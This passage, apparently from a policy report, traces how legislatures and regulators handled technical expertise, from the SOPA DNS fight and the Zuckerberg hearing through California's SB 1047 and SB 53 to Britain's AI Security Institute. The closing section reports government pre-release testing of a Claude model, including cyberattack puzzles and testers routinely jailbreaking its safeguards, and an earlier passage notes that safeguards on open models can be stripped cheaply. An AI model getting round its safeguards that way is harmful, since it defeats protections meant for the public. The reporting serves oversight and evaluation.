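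The engineers did not oppose the rest of the bill. Paul Vixie, one of the five, wrote on CircleID (2011) that they were all copyright owners and strong believers in property rights. They wrote in their paper that Congress could pursue the same goals through the bill's other remedies, such as cutting off pirate sites' income from advertising and card payments.

The House committee called no technical expert at its 16 November hearing, according to eWeek's *House Defeats Amendment to Drop DNS Blocking From Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011). Smith revised the bill afterwards, removing the redirection requirement and letting a provider refuse an order that would harm the system's security. The changes answered part of the engineers' objection, but the software still could not tell a blocked site from an attack.

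When the committee debated the revised bill on 15 December, Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican, suggested that "maybe we ought to ask some nerds about what this really does". Mel Watt, a North Carolina Democrat, thought the security experts were exaggerating, but also said, "I'm not a person to argue about the technology of this." The committee voted 22 to 12 to keep the blocking provision. The majority had some technical arguments. High Tech Forum's *SOPA Hearing DNS Filtering Discussion* describes Bob Goodlatte of Virginia reading out defences of filtering, including one from a technology policy think tank. Howard Berman of California pointed out that blocking was already used against child abuse images and malicious software.

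Darrell Issa, a Republican opponent of the bill, arranged a hearing in his own committee for January 2012. Techdirt's *'Nerds' Finally Get Their SOPA Hearings Over Technical Impact* (2012) listed the witnesses, who included Dan Kaminsky, who co-wrote the paper, and Leonard Napolitano of Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre that had also warned about the bill. On 13 January Smith announced that he would remove DNS blocking "after consultation with industry groups", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Smith to Remove DNS Blocking from SOPA* (2012). Issa then postponed the hearing, and the witnesses never testified. The Texas Tribune's *Anti-Piracy Bill Worries Tech Industry in Texas* (2012) quoted Issa as saying that the bill was still "fundamentally flawed". On 18 January Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark in protest, and two days later Smith shelved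 the whole bill.

The engineers were right that blocking conflicted with DNSSEC and was easy to evade, though the conflict remained mostly theoretical because few browsers ever checked DNSSEC signatures themselves. Their wider warning that blocking would destabilise the internet looks less certain now. Denmark and Italy have blocked piracy sites through the domain name system for years, and the system still works, although in October 2024 Italy's scheme accidentally blocked an address that Google Drive needed.

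A revived OTA might not have changed the December vote. The bill was less than two months old, too new for OTA to have finished a report on it, and the committee already had a technical paper and a warning from a government laboratory. Most members did not want to hear more. What changed Smith's mind is less clear. Google and Facebook opposed the bill for commercial reasons, and the engineers gave them an argument that did not depend on their commercial interests. Patrick Leahy, who sponsored the Senate bill, had mentioned engineers first among the people raising concerns, while Smith mentioned only industry.

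### "Senator, we run ads"

On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared before two Senate committees after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained the personal data of as many as 87 million Facebook users. Forty-four senators questioned him over five hours, according to PBS's *What we learned from Zuckerberg's testimony, and what we still don't know* (2018). Most people remember a single exchange, in which Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Republican, asked how Facebook could sustain a business whose users did not pay, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." WRAL TechWire cited the exchange as evidence that lawmakers did not know the basics of the platform.

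Hatch almost certainly knew the answer to his question. Rolling Stone's *Watching Facebook and Senate Hypocrisy in Real-Time* reported that just before asking it, he had mocked people who were shocked that Facebook and Google shared data with advertisers, asked whether they had ever wondered why the services were free, and said that "nothing in life is free". His question set up a defence of Facebook's business model. Other questions did show confusion, such as one from Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, about "emailing" within WhatsApp.

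Much of the hearing was better than its reputation, as the transcript in iMore's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg testifies before Senate* shows:

- Roger Wicker asked whether Facebook could track people's browsing after they had logged off. Zuckerberg said his team would follow up. Within a week Facebook published an explanation confirming that it collected data from other websites even about people who were logged out.
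- Leahy asked why Facebook had needed repeated requests to remove a call for the death of a Muslim journalist in Myanmar, where United Nations investigators had blamed the company for its part in the violence. Zuckerberg said Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers.
- Lindsey Graham asked what a dissatisfied user could switch to, as the owner of a bad Ford can buy a Chevrolet. Zuckerberg listed categories of competitors but did not name an equivalent service.
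- Amy Klobuchar asked whether he would support a rule that companies must tell users about a data breach within 72 hours. He said it made sense to him.

None of these questions needed a computer science degree, and Graham's was about competition, which senators are well placed to ask about. *Make No Mistake, Mark Zuckerberg's Appearance Fanned the Flames* (Pressman, 2018) called the story of the sharp executive and the goofy lawmakers "the popular and easy take". Zuckerberg pleaded ignorance so often that The Intercept's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Either Ignorant, Deliberately Misleading Congress, or Both* (2018) argued that he either knew very little about his own company or had misled Congress.

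The format made it hard to press him. Each senator had a few minutes, and a witness could use up the time by promising to answer later. Facebook told the Senate in a letter that it had received more than 2,000 written questions from Senate and House committees. Written answers rarely make the news, and senators could not interrupt them. Staff who knew the product could have told a senator in advance that Facebook tracked logged-out users, and the senator could then have asked why. But Congress passed no general privacy law in the next two years because members disagreed over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether users could sue, not because they lacked information about advertising.

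### Attempts to rebuild

Congress began replacing the OTA in 2002, when it gave the GAO up to $500,000 for a trial study of fingerprint and face recognition at the border. The GAO published only 16 technology assessments between then and April 2020. In January 2019, at Congress's request, it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* describes this as the GAO's first new team of that rank in 20 years. The team began with 49 people and planned to grow to between 100 and 140, close to the 143 permanent staff the OTA had been allowed. The GAO says it also gives committees technical help at short notice, which addresses the old complaint about slowness.

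Congress also paid for the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), a review of whether lawmakers needed a separate body. The panel said it had not evaluated reviving the OTA, though the report is sometimes cited as advice against doing so. It assumed that Congress had already chosen the GAO for the job. Michael McCord, a panel member, told a House committee that a revival would not be a terrible idea, but that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that", which made him doubt that support would last. The House had voted $6 million for the office that year, but the final budget left it out.

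The panel recommended strengthening the GAO team and the Congressional Research Service, and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser to help committees recruit specialists. It reasoned that reports are of little use if nobody in Congress has time to read them. It found that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and that members' own offices were spending more of their time answering constituents. The loss of committee staff probably matters at least as much as the OTA's closure, because they draft the bills and choose the witnesses.

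AI has renewed calls to bring back the OTA. Moran (2026) wrote in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six large technology companies employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran, of the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, calls the old office "a resounding success". That description leaves out the delays and the dispute about bias, and a new office would need an answer to both. But the lobbying figure is a good argument for an independent source of technical advice, because committee staff will get advice from somebody and companies currently have the most people available to give it.

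### Technologists inside the enforcement agencies

Enforcement agencies can use technical staff more directly than legislatures, because they have legal powers to demand a company's records. Technologists help them decide which records to demand and understand what they receive.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, appointed its first chief technologist in 2010. In February 2023 its chair, Lina Khan, set up an Office of Technology to work with the agency's lawyers on investigations. The office had about a dozen staff, in an agency of around 1,300.

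The FTC's location data cases show where technical knowledge helps. When someone opens an app with ads, an automated auction sells the ad space in a fraction of a second. Bidders receive the phone's advertising identifier, often with its location, even if they lose. In December 2024 the FTC accused Mobilewalla, a data broker, of keeping information from auctions it did not win, and of collecting more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations. It was the first time the agency had called it unfair to collect auction data for purposes other than the auction. On the same day it accused Gravy Analytics of selling lists of people who had attended medical events or places of worship. Both companies agreed to orders that restricted their use of sensitive location data.

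In an opinion article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Ron De Jesus credits the agency's technical expertise for these cases. That is plausible, especially for Mobilewalla, where investigators had to know what a losing bidder can see. But the FTC had sued another location broker, Kochava, in August 2022, before the office existed, so the office improved an ability the agency already had.

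#### Britain's competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority began building a Data, Technology and Analytics unit in 2018, and the unit had about 50 people by 2022. For its 2020 study of online advertising, the authority obtained a week of British search queries from Google and Microsoft's Bing. It could show from these records, without relying on either company's account, that Google received far more of the rare queries, which help a search engine improve.

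The unit's hardest job concerned Google's plan for its Chrome browser to block third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. Google said this would protect privacy, while rival advertising firms said it would leave Google with data nobody else had. Both could be true, depending on how Google designed the replacement. In February 2022 Google accepted legally binding commitments that let the authority examine the designs and tests before the change took effect. Few competition agencies could have supervised the redesign of a browser, but the work took three years and Google eventually gave up the plan. The authority released Google from the commitments in October 2025.

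#### The European Union's algorithm centre

The European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville in April 2023, with about 30 staff. They help enforce the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission require the largest platforms to provide data and explain how their algorithms work. In January 2025, the Commission ordered X, formerly Twitter, to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and keep records of future changes. Without specialists, the Commission would have had to accept X's explanation or pay consultants to check it. The Commission seldom says which findings came from the centre, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much it contributes.

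### The American cuts since 2025

The second Trump administration removed many of the federal government's technologists within weeks of taking office. It housed Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency in the United States Digital Service, a White House team that repaired government websites. About 40 of the original staff lost their jobs in February 2025, and 21 more resigned together later that month. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 that helped agencies build and buy software.

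Neither team regulated companies, so their loss mainly weakened the government's ability to run its own systems and avoid overpaying for software. The cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau weakened oversight more directly. In February 2025 it dismissed many of the technologists it had placed alongside the staff who examined banks and payment companies. The FTC kept its Office of Technology, but its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May that he planned to shrink the agency from about 1,300 staff to about 1,100. In December 2025 the administration announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists on temporary terms to modernise government systems.

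Some states, by contrast, have hired technical experts for investigations and settlements. De Jesus lists Delaware, California, Connecticut, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas. Minnesota also had a legislator with a long career in computing, Steve Elkins, behind its privacy law, which was the first to require companies to keep an inventory of the data they hold. Investigators can start by asking for that inventory, before having to work out what data the company might have.

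## Artificial intelligence bills, 2023 to 2026

Minnesota's privacy law had a sponsor with a long career in computing, but California's best-known AI bill did not. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, is a lawyer who represents San Francisco. He got much of the content from three co-sponsoring groups, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill. One was the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Opponents, including some of the world's best-known computer scientists, said the bill misunderstood the technology. Readers can check most of the opponents' claims against the long letters both sides published and the bill's several amended versions.

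### What SB 1047 required

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 41 votes to 16, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024), and the Senate gave final approval the next day.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that further trained such a model (fine-tuning) became responsible for the new version only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the calculation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation. No existing model met the $100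 million threshold when the Assembly voted, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

The bill was about "critical harm". This meant mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, similar damage from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms as grave. A developer had to:

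- protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down
- write a safety plan before training began, and publish it with trade secrets removed
- test before release whether the model could cause or help to cause critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests
- hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

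If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The bill left the technical details to people who knew the subject. Companies would write their own safety plans, and a nine-member board would approve the agency's updates. The board would include experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, two academics, and one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. Members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

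### The opponents' technical claims

#### Claims that were true

The best technical objection concerned the shutdown requirement. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose work on image recognition helped start the current AI boom, wrote in a *Fortune* opinion article (2024) that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models, but a company cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

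Wiener had already denied that the requirement went this far. On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he told the two Silicon Valley investment firms that an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), one of the firms, replied that the amendment limited the duty only for copies and modified versions, not for the original "covered model". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mostly criticizes the bill's opponents but agrees that the wording could have caused confusion. On 11 August Wiener still insisted that the bill was clear. The investors had read it more carefully than he had on this point, and the legislature then added the missing words.

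Opponents were also right that the bill relied on an immature science. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that standard tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. Brookings makes a similar point about how hard it is to find out everything a large model can do. But Lofgren also claimed that companies would have to follow official guidance that had not been written. The bill required them only to "consider" such guidance, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a draft in July. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never pass anything.

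Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made a narrower point in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). He said that charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, and that their models help outsiders study the technology. The bill's final text did cover non-governmental groups, though few of them could spend $100 million on one model.

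#### Claims that were false

Li wrote that developers cannot "predict every possible use of their model", which is true, but the bill did not ask them to. When researchers at the California Institute of Technology made a similar complaint, the text required "reasonable assurance" against critical harm and said that this did not mean full certainty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*. Legislators still replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", an older and probably weaker legal standard, and Brookings thinks the misunderstanding contributed to the change. After the bill failed, the state's chamber of commerce still complained about "unrealistic guarantees" (CalChamber, *Artificial Intelligence*).

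The investment firm Y Combinator said that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. An earlier version of the bill did require companies to sign their safety statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means stating something you know to be untrue, so failing to foresee misuse would not count. Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument, that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk and would list every imaginable danger to protect themselves. The legislature removed the perjury clause.

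The claim that the bill would burden start-ups was mostly false. Andreessen Horowitz, whose letter opened by citing its "keen insight into this developing technology", said that even young AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. But it cited the money they had raised from investors, and no model had yet cost that much to train. The firm also warned that three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 calculations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning, and Google, Meta and probably OpenAI had trained the three models from scratch. The firm was right that some start-ups raise very large sums, and Wiener went too far in saying that the bill would never apply to a start-up.

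#### Claims the text could not settle

The largest disagreement was over whether the bill would lead companies to stop publishing their models' weights. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a company had failed to take reasonable care by publishing a dangerous model. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who used to work at Google, told KQED that companies would release fewer open models, which would make it harder for researchers to find problems. The bill's defenders replied that ordinary negligence law already created much of this risk. The answer depended on what courts decided and how cautious company lawyers were, so a closer reading of the bill would not have settled the matter.

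Y Combinator said that companies could avoid the bill by leaving California, and Wiener said it covered anyone doing business there. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text did not say so. The final definition of a developer did not mention California either, so a court would probably have had to decide whether the bill applied to companies outside the state.

The dispute about size was partly technical. Wiener defended the calculation threshold as a way to exclude models that testers had already found incapable of critical harm. Critics called it arbitrary because a smaller model might be just as dangerous. They had a point, since in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time, after training it with well under a tenth of the bill's threshold. That is a good reason to update a threshold often, and the bill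 provided for annual updates. Whether it is a reason to have no threshold depends on how else a regulator could decide, before any testing, which models to examine.

### "Ill-informed"

Some of the most influential opponents made no technical claim. Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the House, said the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". OpenAI's letter of opposition criticised no specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a press release from Wiener. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the company argued national security is a federal responsibility. That argument concerns which government should act, and it would apply however well the bill was drafted.

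The opponents also cited one another. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a journalist's attack on the campaign, describes how Pelosi relied on Li and a letter from members of Congress, and how OpenAI then relied on Pelosi and the same members. By the end, several important people were calling the bill uninformed, although some of what they relied on was wrong.

Experts disagreed about whether the bill was uninformed. Li, Ng and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for the research behind modern AI, supported it, and Bengio called it "technically sound" in Fortune (2024). Legislators had to choose between experts, as the Cambridge review board had done, but they had only a few minutes of floor debate, while the board had heard 75 hours of testimony.

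One of those legislators was Jim Wood, a Democrat and a dentist. In the debate on 28 August, which CalMatters transcribed, he admitted that he did not know a lot about AI, "very little, as a matter of fact". He then argued from what he did know, that Congress is slow to act. California had banned surprise medical bills five years before the federal government did. He recalled a former colleague, Ken Cooley, saying that he preferred his own way of doing something, even if it might be wrong, to everyone else doing nothing. Wood said this was "not quite accurate here" but had some truth in it.

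The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had asked for a veto. Its column *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI* used an ellipsis to join Wood's admission to Cooley's line and presented both as Wood's words. It left out the qualification and examples Wood had given. The column asked how many legislators truly understood AI models, and said that regulators as skilled as the models' designers would be billionaires, not state employees.

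Wood's admission was honest, and the column was right to take it seriously, because a legislator who knows very little about AI cannot tell whether a bill's sponsors have got it right. But the admission is not evidence either way about whether these sponsors had. The column discussed the "kill switch" without mentioning that the legislature had just corrected the wording of that provision. Another supporter, Al Muratsuchi, also said that he did not fully understand AI. He had met one of the sponsors and asked whether the bill would drive developers out of the state, a sensible question from someone without technical training.

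### The veto, the expert panel and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He said that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he did not call legislators ignorant.

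Newsom's first reason, that the bill was too narrow, is hard to reconcile with the bill's history. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the threshold. The legislature later dropped that test and added the $100 million condition, largely to reassure start-ups. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really thought the bill too narrow and blamed the governor's wealthy donors, but it relied on anonymous supporters of the bill and did not show that donors had changed his mind.

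Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state write better rules. Its leaders were Li; Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had campaigned against the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that her company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, and Astral Codex Ten quotes an account that names Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's loudest opponents, among the company's backers.

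The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. The report took no position on any particular bill, but it was more favorable to regulation than the bill's supporters had feared. It said governments should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and could use evidence from experiments, simulations and the history of other industries, such as tobacco. It also found that evidence of AI models helping people make weapons had grown since the March draft, which weakened the complaint by Lofgren and R Street that such harms were hypothetical.

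In January 2025, Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing centre. He added duties for AI companies after the final report came out. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | Do not rely on computing power alone | Over 10^26 calculations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million a year |
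| Published safety plan | Yes | More openness about safety practices | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Recommended | Companies say whether they used any |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No such proposal | No |
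| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No such proposal | No |
| Highest penalty | 30 percent of training computing cost | No figure | $1 million per violation |

The panel seems to have changed the politics more than the substance. SB 1047 already had the published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection that the experts recommended. SB 53 did not make the outside checks they wanted compulsory, and it kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations, which Li had called arbitrary. Most of the provisions it dropped were ones that companies had disliked. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* suggests that SB 53 was more popular because it was less severe, asking companies to report on themselves instead of making them liable. OpenAI still lobbied Newsom, arguing that AI companies should have to meet only federal standards.

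The report made it harder to claim that SB 53 was written without understanding the technology, because a group that included the best-known critic of SB 1047 had recommended much of what the new bill contained. That helped a governor who wanted to sign something. The year of study mostly confirmed what the legislature had already proposed, but the experts did not take up the liability provisions, and those were dropped.

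### Congress and the technologists

Some legislators, meanwhile, cited their own lack of knowledge as a reason to leave AI policy to experts. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that legislators did not know enough to set rules for AI and proposed an expert agency. Lieu has a degree in computer science, so he is better prepared than most of his colleagues. In New Jersey, the sponsor of a bill to create a state AI officer said that people with deep experience, rather than a state legislator, should work out the policy.

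Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, argued in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023) that governments were wrong to hand decisions about jobs, medicine and copyright to computer experts. By his count, only four of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee had non-technical backgrounds.

Mittelsteadt's main example was a task force that Congress set up in 2020 to plan a public computing service for AI researchers. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report gave detailed plans for running the service, but spent two paragraphs on whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out of AI, the problem the service was meant to solve. This is an economic question, and Mittelsteadt thought the evidence showed that in most cases the cost did not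 keep them out.

His point about missing economists is good, but the example is weaker than it looks. Congress had asked for a plan, and Li's article against SB 1047 says academics are at a serious disadvantage in computing power. He did not show that more economists would have changed the recommendation.

Mittelsteadt also described the witnesses at a Senate hearing in May 2023 as "a trio of computer scientists", which shows how loosely people use the label. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Christina Montgomery was a lawyer and executive at IBM, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models, and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job. Senators treated the head of a company as a neutral expert on how to regulate it, and his proposal soon appeared in a Pennsylvania bill.

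Deferring to technologists produced little law. By late September 2026, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### Do lawmakers need to use AI?

Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, an Axios article from September, found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors, several in senior positions, who said they never or rarely used AI. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no." Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that controls spending, said she needed a "primer on AI". Axios did not interview a random sample of politicians, so its count does not show how common this is.

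Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that covers technology, thought he had never used AI. He later said in a statement that nobody needs to take "drugs like heroin" to know that governments should regulate them. John Hickenlooper, a 74-year-old Democratic senator from Colorado, was astonished that any senator did not use AI. "I use it for everything!" he said. Don Beyer, a 76-year-old congressman from Virginia, had gone back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

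Pallone is right that a person can judge a product's harms without using it. Drug regulators rely on trials run by others and on staff who can read the results, and a legislator who tries the drug adds nothing to either. Similarly, chatting with a public AI model will not reveal whether it can help design a virus or how well its maker protects it from theft.

But using AI does help legislators see how quickly it is improving, which they often get wrong. Tim Kaine, a Virginia senator, told Axios that he mainly knew AI as a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong. Someone with only that experience might reasonably conclude that the technology is weak. Kaine also said that he had read a lot about AI, which may well be better preparation for writing a law than using it. Wicker had asked Zuckerberg one of the sharper questions at the 2018 Facebook hearing.

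### The argument that no government can know enough

*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, a 2026 essay from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the debate over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI misses the more important question of whether any government can, and concludes that none can. It draws on Hayek's Austrian school of economics to argue that regulators cannot know "what AI should become", and on the Virginia school, which studies officials and politicians as people pursuing their own interests, to predict that limited oversight will grow into extensive control.

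SB 1047 and SB 53 let companies choose what to build and write their own safety plans, but required them to publish the plans and report accidents. Hayek's objection to central planning applies to a government that tries to choose which AI products should exist, not to these bills. A state can require a company to report the theft of a model without knowing the best future for AI.

Hayek's case for markets also depends on prices that reflect what people know. When a company sells access to a model, the price reflects what the buyer will pay and what the model costs to run. It does not include the losses of a hospital that a criminal later attacks with the model's help, because the hospital had no part in the sale. If the hospital can prove negligence, courts can make the company compensate it under the general law that even Dickinson would keep. If a disaster were large enough to bankrupt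 the company, though, the company could not cover the losses.

The prediction that regulation always grows has a mixed record. The American rules on gene splicing became looser after 1979, Congress removed swaps from regulators' oversight in 2000, and California's second AI bill required less than its first. Both AI bills included a specific number of calculations, though only the second, SB 53, became law, and DeepSeek showed how quickly such a number can become a poor guide. The argument that regulators lack knowledge is useful here as a reason to keep such numbers easy to change, which is difficult when they are written into a statute.

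### What the developers do not know

The industry only partly understands frontier AI, although the claim that regulators do not understand a technology usually assumes that somebody in the industry does. Engineers choose a model's general structure and the data it learns from, and then a training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the rules the model follows. An engineer can read every number and still not know why the model gave a particular answer, so people call these models "black boxes". Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what the numbers do.

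In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz argued against calls for AI safety guidelines in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. On the problem of understanding how AI models reach their conclusions, the firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Interpretability researchers replied that this was false, and later work has supported them. In May 2024 Anthropic identified millions of concepts inside one of its Claude models, but said that these were a small part of what the model had learned and that finding all of them with the same method would cost too much. Altman said the same month that OpenAI had not solved interpretability.

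This was a false technical claim from people who had presented themselves as the experts, and few of the Lords could have checked it. It is also hard to reconcile with the firm's later opposition to SB 1047, when it complained that there were no standard ways to measure whether a model was safe and that executives could only guess at the risks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more candid in an April 2025 essay, writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that outsiders were right to be alarmed. Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it markets itself as the careful developer, but its competitors have admitted much the same.

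*Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, an October 2026 article by Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, argues that AI is moving too fast for its makers to understand, let alone politicians. He asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 members of parliament had the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one, Allison Gardner, who has a doctorate in computational biology. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence for the number, though he is probably right that it is small. An opponent of regulation could say that if even the developers do not understand their models, officials cannot write good rules for them. Supporters of regulation reply that a company that cannot explain its product should have to show that it is safe.

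Supporters have the stronger argument, because a regulator can judge a product without knowing how it works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full explanation of what they do in the brain, and regulators approve new ones on the results of trials. AI tests are much less reliable than clinical trials. But developers do not fully understand how their models work either, which removes the main reason for leaving the decision to them. They still know much that the public does not, such as what their own tests found and how often their safeguards failed. A government can require them to disclose this, or it can examine the models itself, as Britain began to do in 2023.

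## Britain's AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to examine AI models for itself. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding paper of November 2023, acknowledged that ministers did not know enough about AI and said that governments could regulate it well only if they came to understand it better. Six months earlier, Eric Schmidt had said that nobody in government could get AI right. Ministers accepted much the same premise and decided to hire people who might be able to.

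They gave two further reasons for a public testing body. Companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and some tests need knowledge that only governments have. For example, to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents is dangerous, a tester must know which steps defeat most amateurs, and no government wants to share that information with companies.

### Hiring the experts

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became its chair that June, wrote that the responsible department then employed one full-time frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Hogarth recruited from AI companies and universities and set up an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain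 hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

Civil service pay was an obstacle to hiring, which the institute partly overcame by paying technical staff an allowance on top of an ordinary government salary. Its 2025 job advertisements offered researchers between £65,000 and £145,000, and the allowance made up more than half the total at the top of that range. Leading AI companies paid several times as much. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees how departments recruit, also supported urgent hiring of specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judged that the institute had brought excellent people into government despite the lower pay.

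By its own count, the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at both companies. Hiring from the industry is the quickest way to get people who know how these models are made, but it raises questions about conflicts of interest and leaves the institute dependent on a few individuals. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

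The government's 2025 spending review set aside up to £240 million for the institute over several years. Congress let the institute's American counterpart spend up to $10 million in its first year. The institute can also use the government's supercomputers, which helps because some of its tests take a lot of computing power.

Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, the official reason was to focus more sharply on national security threats such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity, objected to the exclusion of bias. Ministers decided which dangers the institute's experts would test for and let them decide how, which was probably the right arrangement.

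### One test from start to finish

In autumn 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The model is long out of date, but the two bodies published an unusually full account of the tests, so readers can follow the whole procedure.

1. Anthropic agreed to the test. No law required it to. Leading companies had accepted the idea of government testing at Bletchley Park, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not let the institute examine a model before release.
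2. The testers got access for a limited period. They chose four subjects: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the safeguards that are supposed to make the model refuse dangerous requests.
3. For cyberattacks, the British team gave the model a computer and a set of puzzles. In each puzzle the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, so the team could score it automatically. The model solved 90 percent of the puzzles meant for people with some technical knowledge but no security training. At the next level, which the testers called apprentice, it solved 36 percent, and the best of the older models they used for comparison solved 29 percent.
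4. The testers tried to talk the model out of its safeguards with tricks known as jailbreaks, and found that they could do so routinely.
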